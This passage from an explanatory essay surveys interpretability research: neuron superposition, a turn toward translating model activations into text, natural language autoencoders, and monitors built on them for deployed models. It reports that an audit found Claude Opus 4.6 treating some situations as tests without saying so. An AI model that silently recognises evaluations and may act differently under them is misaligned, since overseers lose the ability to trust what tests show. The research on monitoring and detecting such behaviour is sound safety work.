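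Other work supports part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects neurons to be mostly free of superposition, but thinks something like it occurs in the residual stream, the running hidden state to which each layer adds. If so, understandable neurons would not make the whole hidden state equally easy to read.

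An understandable neuron may still be one of Ramsey's receptors, or one of many local rules. It also need not recur in other models, since Gurnee and colleagues found close counterparts for only a few per cent of GPT-2's neurons.

Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable components. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. The team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away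 from full reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a language model's hidden states into text. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that text. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

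That confirmation was needed because the training does not directly reward true explanations. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the hidden state, which meets only the first of Harding's criteria. The model might not use that information, and the text might express it in a way that misleads a human reader. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

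The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Cammarata's figures concern single neurons, while Anthropic's team wanted to know how all of a model's components work together. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons to process one token, labeling each one correctly would still leave most of the work of explaining how they interact.
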